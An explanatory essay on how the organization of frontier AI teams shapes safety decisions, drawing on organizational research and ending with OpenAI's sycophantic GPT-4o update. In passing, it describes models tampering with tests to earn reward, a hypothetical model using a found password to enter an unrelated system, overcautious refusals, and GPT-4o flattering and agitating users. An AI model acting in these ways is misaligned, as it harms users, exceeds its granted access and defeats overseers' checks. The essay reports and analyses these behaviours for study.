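# How the organization of AI model teams affects where safety decisions are made

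## How a frontier model is built and who can decide about its safety

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, and they increasingly work as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer without a person involved at each step. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Building one takes months and requires a wide range of skills, from collecting text to running a commercial service. Companies divide this work differently. A single team may handle a model from start to finish, or the model may pass from group to group. Safety staff may work inside these teams or separately.

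The division matters because building a model involves many safety decisions, choices that trade a risk of harm against speed, capability, cost or usefulness. Only a few are made in formal meetings about whether to launch. Most are technical choices that an engineer or team leader makes in their ordinary work. How a company organizes its staff affects who makes these decisions, what that person knows at the time and whether anyone else can intervene. Companies publish little about their internal structure, so much of what outsiders know comes from reporters, former employees and people who talk to current employees in confidence.

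### From data selection to release

Developers who want a model to be good at programming and biology start with web pages, books, computer code and scientific papers, at least hundreds of millions of documents in all. Somebody has to decide whether to remove the documents that could help a reader make a biological weapon. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested what such a filter does. The filter first checks every document against a list of keywords, and a small language model then judges the content of any document that contains two or more of them. More than nine in ten documents never reach the second check, so the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

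The researchers then trained several models, small ones by current standards, on filtered and unfiltered text. The filtered models had far less of the dangerous knowledge and did no worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to add that knowledge, lasting more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added only after the main training. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that it finds through a search tool. But the difficulty of reversing the choice of data matters more to the question of who decides. The filter itself took a day and a half to run, but O'Brien and colleagues had to train each model from scratch to compare filtered models with unfiltered ones. A company that regrets its choice of data must also retrain from scratch, at vastly greater cost, or rely on the weaker safeguards added after the main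 training.

The text is then used in pretraining, the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns by predicting what comes next. The safety decisions at this stage are when to start the run, whether to pause it and how well to guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model and that a thief would want to copy. A pause is technically simple because engineers save the model at intervals and can resume from the last copy, but it delays the run and leaves hardware idle. Changing what went into the run is harder. Companies make only a few of these large runs each year, and teams have to fit their improvements into them, according to Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an essay by the researcher Nathan Lambert. If a biology filter isn't ready in time for a run, it presumably has to wait for the next model.

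Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model behaves. Much of it is reinforcement learning, or training by reward, so the typical safety decision is what to reward. If the programming model is rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests, it may learn to tamper with the tests. If it is rewarded too much for refusing risky questions, it will refuse to help biology students. Mistakes at this stage are easier to correct than earlier ones. Lambert worked on the post-training of Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. He reports that the team evaluated about 1,000 versions between July and November 2024, and that at least 80% of its experiments ran on the smallest model and finished in under a day. A frontier company works with much bigger models and many more tests, but it too can usually go back to an earlier copy and try again.

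Evaluation comes next, though in practice it overlaps with training. Staff test what the model can do, including things they hope it cannot do, such as breaking into computer systems. They also choose how securely to run the tests. A sealed-off machine is safer, but one connected to the outside world is easier to set up and may give a more realistic result. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* listed better security for research environments among the company's new safeguards, after an incident in a model evaluation that involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Postponing a test by a week only delays the work by a week, while damage to another company's computers cannot be undone.

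A company's own staff may start using the model before its public release, a step known as internal deployment. A strong programming model is immediately useful to its makers, so they face pressure to give staff early and broad access. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model until stricter safeguards were in place, because the model had turned out to be much better at cybersecurity tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). A company can withdraw access within minutes, but by then the model may have written code that other systems depend on, and someone would have to review it.

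In the last stage, the staff of the release organization turn the trained model into a product. They write the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), set up filters on inputs and outputs, and run the launch approval. They can also hold a model back. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reported in September that OpenAI had done so with GPT-6.1. After launch, a company can still tighten a filter or bring back the previous version if it keeps the model on its own servers, but not if it has published the weights for anyone to download, because it cannot recall the copies.

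The hardest choices to reverse are the first, selecting the data, and the last, releasing the model openly. The company selects the data before anyone has seen what the model can do. Fixes are easier to make in the stages between, so a company that discovers a problem late will be tempted to fix it there, with a filter or another round of post-training, even if the cause lies in the data.

### Two ways to divide the work

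An end-to-end team works under one leader and carries a model from training to release. The leader who chose the data also sees the biology test results, knows what the filter left in, and can weigh a new training run against a quick patch. That leader also has the most to gain from an on-time launch. In a functional organization, separate groups handle pretraining, post-training and release, each with its own leader. Each group gets good at its own work. But the post-training group receives a model whose data it did not choose, and the release group receives one whose rewards it did not set, so both depend on the earlier groups to tell them what they know about the risks.

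The functional form may be the common one. In *The Five Camps of Language Model Development* (2025), Colin Raffel, a researcher in the field, says he thinks that semi-isolated teams build many frontier models, with one team each for areas such as architecture, pretraining data and post-training. This is his impression and isn't based on a survey. He doubts that the work divides so neatly. Among the questions that fall between the teams, he lists how to filter pretraining data to suit the behaviour that post-training is meant to bring out. The biology filter is an example. He puts evaluation and the study of risks in separate camps, outside the five that make the model more capable.

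Lambert's essay of 19 March 2025 is the fullest public account of how companies manage these teams. It rests partly on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier laboratories, so readers cannot tell which company does what. By his account, the core teams that build language models stay small even as their companies grow. A company can add staff only where groups do not need to design their parts together, which he calls co-design. Collecting data, writing evaluations and many product decisions scale easily. The few people who make the final choices on architecture and data are a bottleneck that he thinks hiring cannot relieve. Post-training can take in improvements almost continuously, while pretraining can do so only a few times a year. Post-training work can also be divided to some extent. Large laboratories often have a separate team for reasoning, and one group can work on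 training methods while another handles the model's character.

He favors a small core because he thinks big teams become political. People guard their territory, but building a model depends on information travelling up from those who run the experiments. He warns that the system will "crumble" if senior directors insist on results from their own departments before they let a model out. This doesn't necessarily count against every extra approval step, because those directors want their own work to go into the model, while a safety reviewer may have nothing to add to it.

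Lambert's advice is about making good models and hardly mentions safety staff, but it has consequences for them. If he is right, a safety team at some distance from the core can still write and run tests, but it will struggle to influence the choice of data, because a handful of people who work closely together make those decisions. He also recommends keeping long-term research apart from the teams that train the next model or two, to protect it from their deadlines. This would protect researchers who study the dangers of future systems, but it would also keep them rather far from the current one.

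Bryan Catanzaro, one of three vice-presidents who lead Nvidia's Nemotron models, described an effort of about 500 people in *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, an Interconnects interview from early 2026. Separate groups at Nvidia had been producing overlapping models and data until their leaders agreed to build one thing together. The project now has about twenty areas, each with a "pilot in command" who gathers proposals, asks for experiments and settles the technical question. Catanzaro stressed that this is one person, not a committee. The arrangement falls between the two forms because it has specialist groups, as in a functional organization, but also a common product and a named decision-maker for each area.

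Post-training has also begun to split into separate parts. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a method that spread through several laboratories in the first half of the year. A company first trains several specialist models, such as one for mathematics and one for programming. A general model then produces its own answers, and training pushes it, word by word, towards what the relevant specialist would have written. The method appeals partly for organizational reasons, since different groups can work on their specialists in parallel. Lambert said in the accompanying Interconnects conversation, *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, that to run such a complicated process "you really are wrangling an org chart".

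One of the specialists for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, the model that introduced the method, was a safety model. One group can thus produce the safety behaviour, which someone else then merges into the whole. Nvidia's researchers found that specialists whose training had differed too much did not combine well, and they attributed this to developing the models in parallel. The merged model also fell somewhat short of its specialists on most of the benchmarks that Lambert and Timbers looked at. Those benchmarks measured ability, so a company would have to test the finished model to find out whether a refusal to help with a pathogen survives the merge as well as algebra does. The group that trained the safety specialist may not be the one that runs that test.

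Lambert has since put the general point more strongly, saying on an August 2026 podcast quoted in *Lessons from Nathan Lambert* that the skill of researchers and the org chart can change a model's output by "multiples". He also sees a cultural difference, which he describes in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, his report on a visit to Chinese laboratories that May. Building a model means shelving some people's good ideas for the sake of the whole, and he thinks researchers in China accept this more readily than Americans, who have learned to speak up for their work. He also found that far fewer of them had developed views on the long-term social risks of AI. These are one visitor's impressions, and a reader who works at one of the laboratories objected in the comments that rivalry between them is real and that people may have hidden it from a guest. Still, if the impressions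 are roughly right, the readiness to speak up that makes a large team hard to run is also what a company relies on when an engineer notices something dangerous.

### Where the safety staff sit

Safety staff can be embedded, meaning they report to the leaders who are building the model, or they can form a separate team whose reporting line does not run through those leaders. Either arrangement can occur with either form of building team, which gives four combinations.

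| | Embedded safety staff | Separate safety team |
|---|---|---|
| **End-to-end team** | One leader hears the warning and makes the trade-off. The dispute may never leave the team. | One leader builds the model and another executive's staff test it. A dispute goes to the superior they share. |
| **Functional organization** | Each group has its own safety staff and settles its own trade-offs. A risk that builds up across stages may have no owner. | The safety team follows the model through every handover and depends on each group for information. |

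xAI offers an example of the embedded kind at the top of a company. Jimmy Ba, a cofounder, led both research and safety there until he left in February 2026, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). OpenAI moved in the same direction that summer. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that the company was merging the two functions under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, departed, and Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, likewise described the new post as one in charge of both research and safety teams.

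A change like OpenAI's also shows that the line between embedded and separate safety teams is not sharp. A safety team can keep its name, staff and daily tasks while its head starts reporting to a research executive. The team may notice little difference, but one person responsible for both research and safety now settles disputes between them. A company can also have some safety staff who are embedded and others who are separate. The people who write training examples of good refusals need to work closely with the post-training team, or their examples will not fit the rest of the training process. The people who test for dangerous abilities have less need to be close and more reason to be independent. An outsider therefore learns little from hearing that a company's safety staff are embedded or separate without knowing which decision is at stake.

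### Advising, blocking, approving and overruling

Having a place on the org chart is also different from having the right to decide. Suppose a company has announced a Thursday launch. On Monday a safety tester, Ines, finds that in 4 of 200 trials the new model came across a password in a file and used it to enter a system unrelated to its task. She wants three more weeks. Marc, who runs the product, wants to launch and fix the fault in the next update. Dana is the chief executive.

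If Ines has only the right to advise, Marc decides whether to launch. Her advice may be excellent and may even change his mind, but he can also read it and still launch on Thursday without breaking any rule.

If the head of a safety team has a veto, she can stop a launch, but the model still goes out if she does nothing. The veto is therefore useless if her team has no time to run the test or the results arrive too late. Using it is also unpleasant, because everyone can see the delay and knows who caused it, while the harm she wants to prevent has not happened and might never happen.

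If Ines has a right to approve, the launch cannot go ahead until she signs. This makes the launch a gate, a point at which work may not continue without the consent of a named person or body. Marc is then the one in a hurry to get the tests done, and he has to bring her the evidence. A veto and a right to approve both let her say no, but if she is overworked, on holiday or unsure, the launch goes ahead under a veto and waits under a right to approve.

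Finally, Dana may be able to overrule Ines. If so, Ines's veto or missing signature only forces Dana to make the decision herself. That can be a strong check if Dana has to put her reasons in writing and the board reads them, but a much weaker one if a short phone call is enough. Overruling a formal refusal also makes Dana clearly responsible for the result. If Ines had only advised, Marc could say afterwards that he had weighed her concern.

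Ines may have the right to approve and still report to Marc, who sets her pay and decides whether she gets more testers. Even if she works on a separate team, her approval may come too late. If it is required only for the public launch, staff may by Monday have spent two months using the model, which would have had the same habit of picking up passwords. And if the fault comes from the data or the rewards, three weeks is enough time for a better filter and perhaps another round of post-training, but not for a new pretraining run.

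Her decision also depends on what she sees. If one of Marc's engineers had noticed the four trials first and left them out of the summary as noise, Ines would have signed on Wednesday. She would still have had formal authority, the recognized right to decide, but whoever wrote the summary would have had real authority, which is effective control over the decision.

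## What organizational research predicts

There are only a few frontier AI companies, and they disclose too little for anyone to measure how their organization affects safety. But car makers, software firms and governments also split complicated work among many people, and researchers have studied the effects for more than half a century. Five of their results each lead to a prediction that can be tested against real cases, though each result rests on assumptions that only partly fit AI companies.

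### Products that copy the organization

Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, argued that organizations can only design systems whose structure copies their own lines of communication, which programmers call Conway's law. He reasoned that if two parts of a system work together, their designers must have talked to agree on how the parts would connect. A map of the connections in the finished system will therefore look like a map of who talked to whom. In one of his examples, a research organization put five people on a compiler (a program that translates a programming language for the machine) for the language COBOL and three on one for ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

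Conway made another point that matters more for safety. Somebody has to divide up the work before the design begins, and that division excludes every design that would need people in different groups to talk to each other. Each further delegation excludes more. These designs never come up, so nobody rejects them. Suppose the best protection against biological misuse is a data filter that removes exactly what post-training is bad at suppressing. To build it, the people who choose the pretraining data would have to talk regularly to the people who test refusals. If they don't, the company will end up with a filter and some refusal training that two groups designed separately.

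Conway put the word "proof" in quotation marks and admitted in a footnote that his claim might be trivial, depending on what one counts as negotiation. In *The Mirroring Hypothesis*, Colfer and Baldwin (2016) reviewed 142 studies that compared technical dependencies (which parts may have to change when another part changes) with ties between people, such as regular communication, a shared location or a common employer. Of the fifty studies that looked for a match in firms and industries, 70% found a clear one, 22% a partial one and 8% none. Ten of the eighteen studies of open collaborative projects, mostly open-source software, found no match. Colfer and Baldwin think that digital tools allow people to coordinate without the ties that a firm relies on. In *Toward a Contingent Model of Mirroring Between Product and Organization*, however, Leo (2019) calls the support for the mirroring hypothesis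 inconsistent.

Colfer and Baldwin see copying as a way to save attention, since people who depend on each other's work talk often and everyone else can get on with their own. It causes trouble when a company divides the work before it understands which parts depend on each other, and ten of the studies described firms that did this and performed poorly. Ford, for example, moved quickly in the 1990s and early 2000s to have suppliers design and test whole sections of its cars, and the attempt failed. Hyundai went about it more slowly and appeared to be succeeding. In five other studies, firms had adapted so well to their product's existing design that they were harmed by a new one. All twenty studies of firms whose staff knew more than their own tasks required reported good results, although Colfer and Baldwin warn that management scholars like to study successful companies.

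Conway's law fits an AI model less well than it fits a compiler. The phases of a compiler are separate pieces of code, whereas every stage of training changes the same set of weights, and nobody can identify which part of the finished model the post-training group made. The law should therefore apply better to the filters, system prompts and tests around a model than to the model itself. But the blending of the stages also makes it hard to know in advance how one depends on another, and the ten firms went wrong in this situation. However, AI researchers work in shared code and can see each other's experiments, much like open-source developers, so the boundaries between their teams may matter less than those in a car company.

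If the law holds for AI companies, many safety failures should involve work that each of two teams had reason to think the other was handling. The company's first fix should also be one that a single team can make alone, such as a new filter, even if the cause lies elsewhere. It would be evidence against these predictions if a company with separate teams quickly traced a fault back through several stages and fixed it at the source.

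### Strong project leaders

The obvious remedy for groups that do not talk to each other is to put one person in charge of the whole product. The best-known evidence on this comes from *Product Development in the World Auto Industry*, in which Clark, Chew and Fujimoto (1987) studied 29 projects at twenty car companies. Each project produced a new model or a major redesign. Six were developed in the United States, twelve in Japan and eleven in Europe. The researchers used questionnaires, interviews and internal documents to sort the projects into three organizational forms.

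A functional project has no project manager, and departments such as body engineering and chassis engineering coordinate through their own managers and rules. A lightweight project manager coordinates the departments but has low status and little say over the car. A heavyweight project manager has the same rank as the head of a major department, works directly with the engineers and is responsible for every aspect of the car.

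| Form of project | Projects | Engineering hours | Months from concept to market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 6 | 6.9 million | 66 |
| Lightweight manager | 19 | 4.4 million | 53 |
| Heavyweight manager | 4 | 2.3 million | 46 |

The hours are estimates of what each car would have needed if the company had designed every part from scratch. Among the projects where the researchers could count the people involved, functional projects averaged 1,421 engineers and heavyweight projects averaged 333.

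These gaps overstate the leader's contribution. When Clark and colleagues adjusted for differences between the cars, heavyweight projects still needed 4.6 million fewer hours than functional ones and finished 17.5 months sooner. But most of the heavyweight projects and none of the functional ones were Japanese, and Japanese companies had other advantages. After also adjusting for this, the differences fell to 3.4 million hours and 10.5 months, and the latter was no longer statistically significant. There were only four heavyweight projects, and the companies chose which projects to submit, usually ones they considered successful. The study is decent evidence that strong leaders reduce the hours a project needs, but its evidence that they shorten projects is rather weak.

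It also reports that engineers who make the tools for stamping car body panels can start before the body design is finished, which saves time if they and the designers keep exchanging unfinished drawings and objections. The Japanese projects overlapped these stages most and communicated constantly, and one in six reached the market late. The American projects overlapped them somewhat less and shared information mainly through formal releases. Their engineers ran into frequent surprises, and half of the projects were late. Safety testers who examine an early version of an AI model while training continues are in a similar position to the toolmakers. If they receive only a copy of the model and a deadline, they may write a careful report on a version that won't be released.

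A close-knit team also has a disadvantage. Among the Japanese projects, those that took longer than expected also used more hours than expected, while elsewhere the two were almost unrelated. Clark and colleagues explain that when one part of an integrated project falls behind, the rest of the team keeps working and has to keep adjusting. In a functional organization, people unaffected by the delay work on something else. If the same is true of AI, a safety delay takes up more staff time in an end-to-end team than in a functional organization. The three weeks requested by Ines, the safety tester in the Thursday launch example, would then take up three weeks of everyone's time.

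Clark and Wheelwright (1992), in *Organizing and Leading "Heavyweight" Development Teams*, described four types of team. The fourth is the autonomous team, whose members leave their departments and answer only to the project leader. An end-to-end AI team falls between the heavyweight and autonomous types, depending on whether its members still belong to a department elsewhere in the company. Clark and Wheelwright recommended heavyweight teams for mature companies facing fast change, but found these teams hard to manage.

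A company that organizes around model teams mainly gives up specialist depth. Hobday (2000), in *The Project-Based Organisation*, compared a company organized around projects with one organized more by function. The project form was good at combining different kinds of knowledge and coping with uncertainty, but weak at routine tasks, sharing resources between projects, and technical development and learning across the whole company. NUS Computing's *Designing Better Software Teams* describes a similar trade-off in software, where teams that own a complete feature move fast but may let the overall design drift, while teams that own one component have deeper expertise but need more coordination. In an AI company, four biosecurity specialists spread over four model teams would each know their own model well, but they might repeat one another's testing mistakes because none of them would see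 the other three models. Hobday's remedy is to appoint coordinators who work across projects. For safety, such a coordinator would track biological risk in every model the company builds.

The car study did not examine safety. It measured the hours and months that development took and left the quality of the cars for later work. A carmaker's project leader has to meet legal standards and pass crash tests that the project cannot change, while the leader of an AI team often has a say in what counts as safe enough. Clark and colleagues also chose a kind of development with little doubt about technical feasibility, whereas nobody knows beforehand everything that a new AI model will be able to do.

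An end-to-end AI team should repair a fault faster than a functional organization once its leader agrees the fault is serious, because the leader can change the data, the rewards and the release plan without negotiating with another department. The end-to-end team should do worse on risks that take years of specialist work to understand, or that its leader does not consider serious. Useful evidence would be how long the repair took after the first warning, and whether the people who understood the risk were still there to work on the next model.

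### Who has the information

Even a strong leader can weigh only the risks they hear about. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modeled this limit mathematically in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In their model, a superior has the formal authority to choose between several projects, some of them disastrous. She learns enough to pick the one she prefers with probability E, and a subordinate with somewhat different preferences learns enough with probability e. If the superior is informed, she decides. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favorite, and she accepts it because he knows the options and partly shares her interests, which makes his recommendation better than a guess. His choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e.

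In the earlier example, Dana, the chief executive, is the superior, and Marc, who runs the product and wants to launch on Thursday, is the subordinate. Marc's team works with the model every day, so e is 0.9. After a thorough review, Dana has a 0.6 chance of understanding the choice well enough to make it herself, so E is 0.6 and Marc's preference prevails with probability 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36. If the company shortens the review and E falls to 0.2, that probability doubles to 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, even though Dana has the same title and the same right to say no. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect does not depend on them.

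The example keeps e fixed. In Aghion and Tirole's full analysis it would rise, because Marc has more reason to study the options when Dana is less likely to override him. They consider this extra initiative an advantage of having a superior who is too busy to interfere. They also list several conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including overloaded superiors and urgent decisions. A frontier AI company usually has both before a launch.

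Initiative matters for safety staff as well. If Dana tends to make up her mind before she has read Ines's report, Ines gains little by spending another weekend on her 200 trials. A company that wants its testers to search hard for faults has to let their findings decide the outcome at least some of the time. A shorter review can even favor safety. If Ines is the only one who understands the test results and Dana trusts her, Dana depends on her more when there is less time for review.

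Some of the assumptions fit this case poorly. In Aghion and Tirole's basic version, the superior finds things out for herself, whereas Dana learns most of what she knows about the model from the people who built it. Marc can lower E by leaving four trials out of a summary. E can also fall without his intending it, because information gets lost when each department passes on only what seems relevant to it, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls structural secrecy. In the economists' version, the two do nothing if neither is informed, but an AI company with an announced launch date will probably launch. In that case, Marc's Thursday launch goes ahead whenever Dana is uninformed, which is 40% of the time with the long review and 80% with the short one. The economists also assume that anyone who looks into a project learns its true value, but Marc may sincerely believe he understands a model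 that will surprise him too.

Cases can still test the main idea. If it is right, more decisions should go the way the model's builders want when a company shortens its safety review without changing its rules. How many days the reviewers had, who ran the tests and who wrote the summary that the decision-maker read should also predict the outcome better than which committee approved the launch.

### Whether a second reviewer helps

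Dana could protect herself by asking for a second opinion. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out when this helps. They compared what they called hierarchies, where every reviewer must approve a project, with polyarchies, where any one reviewer's approval is enough. All reviewers sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones.

Suppose, again with made-up figures, that each reviewer at an AI company passes 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, and that two reviewers judge each model independently. If both must approve, 81% of safe models pass (0.9 × 0.9) and 4% of unsafe ones do (0.2 × 0.2). If one approval is enough, a model fails only when both reviewers reject it, so 99% of safe models pass (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) and 36% of unsafe ones do (1 − 0.8 × 0.8).

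| Rule | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% |
| Both of two must approve | 81% | 4% |
| Either of two may approve | 99% | 36% |
| Both must approve, but the second copies the first half the time | 85.5% | 12% |
| All of four must approve, but each of the last three copies the first half the time | 77% | 4.3% |

If one model in ten is unsafe, then out of every hundred models, requiring a second reviewer's approval stops about eight safe ones and between one and two unsafe ones that a single reviewer would have released. The requirement is therefore worthwhile only if releasing an unsafe model does at least five times as much damage as holding back a safe one. That is easily true of a model that might help someone make a pathogen, but may not be true of a chatbot that is sometimes rude.

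Companies can unintentionally let either of two parties approve a release, though few would adopt that rule openly. For example, if a safety board refuses a public launch but the head of a product may offer the same model to selected customers as a preview, approval from either one is enough for the model to reach customers.

Copying is an addition to Sah and Stiglitz's basic calculation, in which reviewers judge independently. If the second reviewer always copies the first, 20% of unsafe models pass, compared with 4% if she judges for herself. If she copies half the time, 12% pass, which is three times as many as with full independence and removes half the benefit of adding her. Adding more reviewers is a poor substitute for independence. In the last row of the table, four people have to sign, but the company still does slightly worse on both safe and unsafe models than with two independent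 reviewers, because later reviewers tend to repeat the first reviewer's errors.

Even careful reviewers who are willing to object may repeat each other's conclusions because they read the same test results. A separate safety team that relies on the product team's evaluations will miss whatever those evaluations miss, even though it has its own reporting line. An embedded tester who designs her own tests may have more independent evidence, although she has a harder time saying no to her boss. The order in which reviewers speak also matters, since it is easier to agree with a colleague who has just approved than to disagree.

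In practice, companies usually resubmit a rejected model. If a company resubmits an unsafe model with few changes until it passes, and both reviewers judge it afresh each time, the chance that it gets through rises from 4% on one attempt to about 18% over five, which is almost as high as with a single reviewer judging it once. Resubmission is harmless, or even the purpose of a review, if the company has fixed the fault in the meantime. Sah and Stiglitz's projects are also simply good or bad, whereas a model may be safe behind a strict filter and unsafe without it, so a reviewer often has to decide on conditions as well as whether to approve it. A reviewer's error rate also depends on the time available, and is higher with two days than with two weeks.

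Outsiders should therefore learn little about how well a company catches dangerous models by counting its approval steps. Companies whose reviewers have their own tests and their own access to the model should catch more dangerous models than companies with more approval steps. When several reviewers miss a fault, the cases should show that they relied on the same evidence, or that the later reviewers knew and trusted the earlier verdict.

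### Many hands

Adding reviewers also makes it harder to say who is to blame when something goes wrong. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. He argued that so many officials contribute to what a government does that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result.

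The biology filter shows how this could happen in an AI company. The data group leaves some risky papers in because it expects post-training to teach the model to refuse. The post-training group does a reasonable amount of refusal training because it believes the filter has removed the worst papers. The release group sees that both groups have done their work and approves the model. When someone later gets dangerous instructions out of the model, each group can defend what it did.

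Thompson wanted to judge people one by one, by asking whether they contributed to the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is a weaker excuse for someone whose job was to find out. He also rejected the excuse that somebody else would have done it anyway, an argument familiar from the race between AI companies. He disagreed with the common view that the person at the top is responsible for everything. That view is simple, but the leader may have had no real part in the decision, and leaders who solemnly take full responsibility often do so to end the discussion and then suffer no consequences. He also disagreed with blaming the whole organization, another common answer, because it treats the engineer who objected like the manager who ignored her.

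David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus found something close to the problem of many hands in AI development. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), they interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, academia and open-source projects about responsible AI guidelines, which ask developers to consider how their systems might cause harm. The engineers often did not think these questions were theirs to answer. Some felt they lacked the power or knowledge, and others felt the job belonged to whoever came before or after them in the supply chain. Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from separate parts that people can use without knowing what is inside. Modularity is good engineering, and Colfer and Baldwin describe hiding information between parts as the basic way to keep a complex system manageable. But it also gets engineers used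 to relying on other people's parts without asking what might be wrong with them.

The interview findings do not transfer directly to frontier companies. The developers interviewed often worked with parts from other organizations, over which they had no control. The groups inside OpenAI or Google share a chief executive, who can make one person responsible for biological risk from the data to the release. Staff at these companies have also heard far more about the dangers of AI than an ordinary software developer has, and some took their jobs because of those dangers. In addition, 27 interviews can show how engineers talk about responsibility but not how often harm follows. The officials Thompson wrote about worked under laws and legislatures that could force them to explain themselves, while an AI company can keep most of its internal decisions private.

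Even so, the two works suggest what to expect after an incident. In a functional organization, each group should be able to show that it did its own job, and the company will probably describe a failed process without saying who accepted the risk. With an end-to-end team, it should be easier to tell who accepted the risk because one leader was in charge throughout, although that leader may also be blamed for a problem that nobody reported to them. If functional organizations turn out to identify a responsible person just as readily, the division into teams matters less here than whether somebody wrote down before the launch whose decision it was.

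## Changes made after training: GPT-4o and Grok

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people and agree with almost anything. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a series of failures with its chatbot Grok between February 2025 and January 2026. Most of the changes behind these episodes came late, in post-training or at release, when a model is easy to change and many people can change it. Some OpenAI staff had doubts about the GPT-4o update before its release. At xAI, it is often unclear whether anyone with the power to object had looked at the change.

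### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its staff usually test many small changes separately and then combine them into one model. One change in the April update added a reward to the reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Others involved memory and fresher data, and each change had looked like an improvement by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model's sycophancy included flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health or make them emotionally dependent.

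Before the launch, OpenAI put the combined model through four kinds of check.

| Check | Result for the April update | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (prepared tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality) | Generally good | Supported the launch |
| Safety evaluations, mostly for help with deliberate misuse | High scores | Could block a launch |
| Hands-on testing by internal experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | Advice only |
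| A/B test (a small group of users gets the new version) | Users liked it | Tipped the balance |

None of the four launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Researchers in another part of the company were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but OpenAI had not made their work part of the launch process. Conway's law predicts gaps of this kind, although OpenAI does not say that the groups had failed to talk.

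The A/B test was a poor check for flattery. OpenAI scored it by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the new reward had trained the model on the same sort of ratings. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery will do well in a test that counts approval, so the favorable result added little new evidence.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the GPT-4o update, and that by then his product team paid close attention to how many people came back each day or week. Engineers made many versions of the model, shortlisted those with the highest intelligence and safety scores, and tested them on users. Four employees said that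 users preferred the answers of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return daily.

OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what the company calls a "vibe check". The team thought that HH praised users extravagantly and was too eager to prolong conversations. Three employees said that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI launched HH despite the team's concerns.

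OpenAI's account is a little different. It wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts may be true, since OpenAI also admitted that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while. If the Slack discussion never became a formal test result, whoever made the decision could have heard that the model felt slightly off, even though the team's complaint was much more specific. But the employees were speaking months later, when OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, and they may have remembered the warning as clearer than it was.

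Nobody has publicly established who made the final choice. OpenAI writes that "we" decided, and the reporters write that performance metrics took priority. Turley oversaw the update, but that doesn't prove he made the final choice.

Many product companies would probably also have launched with good results from automated tests and user trials and only a vague unease among expert testers. But OpenAI has expert testers to catch what the other tests miss, so their judgment matters most when it differs from those results. If the company follows the other results every time they disagree, the expert testers' review never changes the decision.

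### The withdrawal and the new launch rules

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the company could see from users' complaints and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Staff changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the behavior, and on Monday they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so the update could reach a great many of them within a few days.

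Conway's law also suggested that a company's first fix would be one that a single team can make alone, and the change to the system prompt fits that prediction. But teams from across the company met on the Monday to examine the ingredients of HH, and they found the overweighted user ratings within days. This joint work counts somewhat against the prediction, although the teams only had to look back one stage, from release to post-training.

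The earlier version, GG, dated from late March and had a similar fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not return to a version before GG because it wanted to keep GG's gains in science, mathematics and coding. Keeping GG was also a safety decision, and perhaps a more important one than launching HH, because OpenAI did not replace GPT-4o with a less validating default model until August. The company had combined changes to the model's personality and abilities in a single update, so it could not easily undo one and keep the other.

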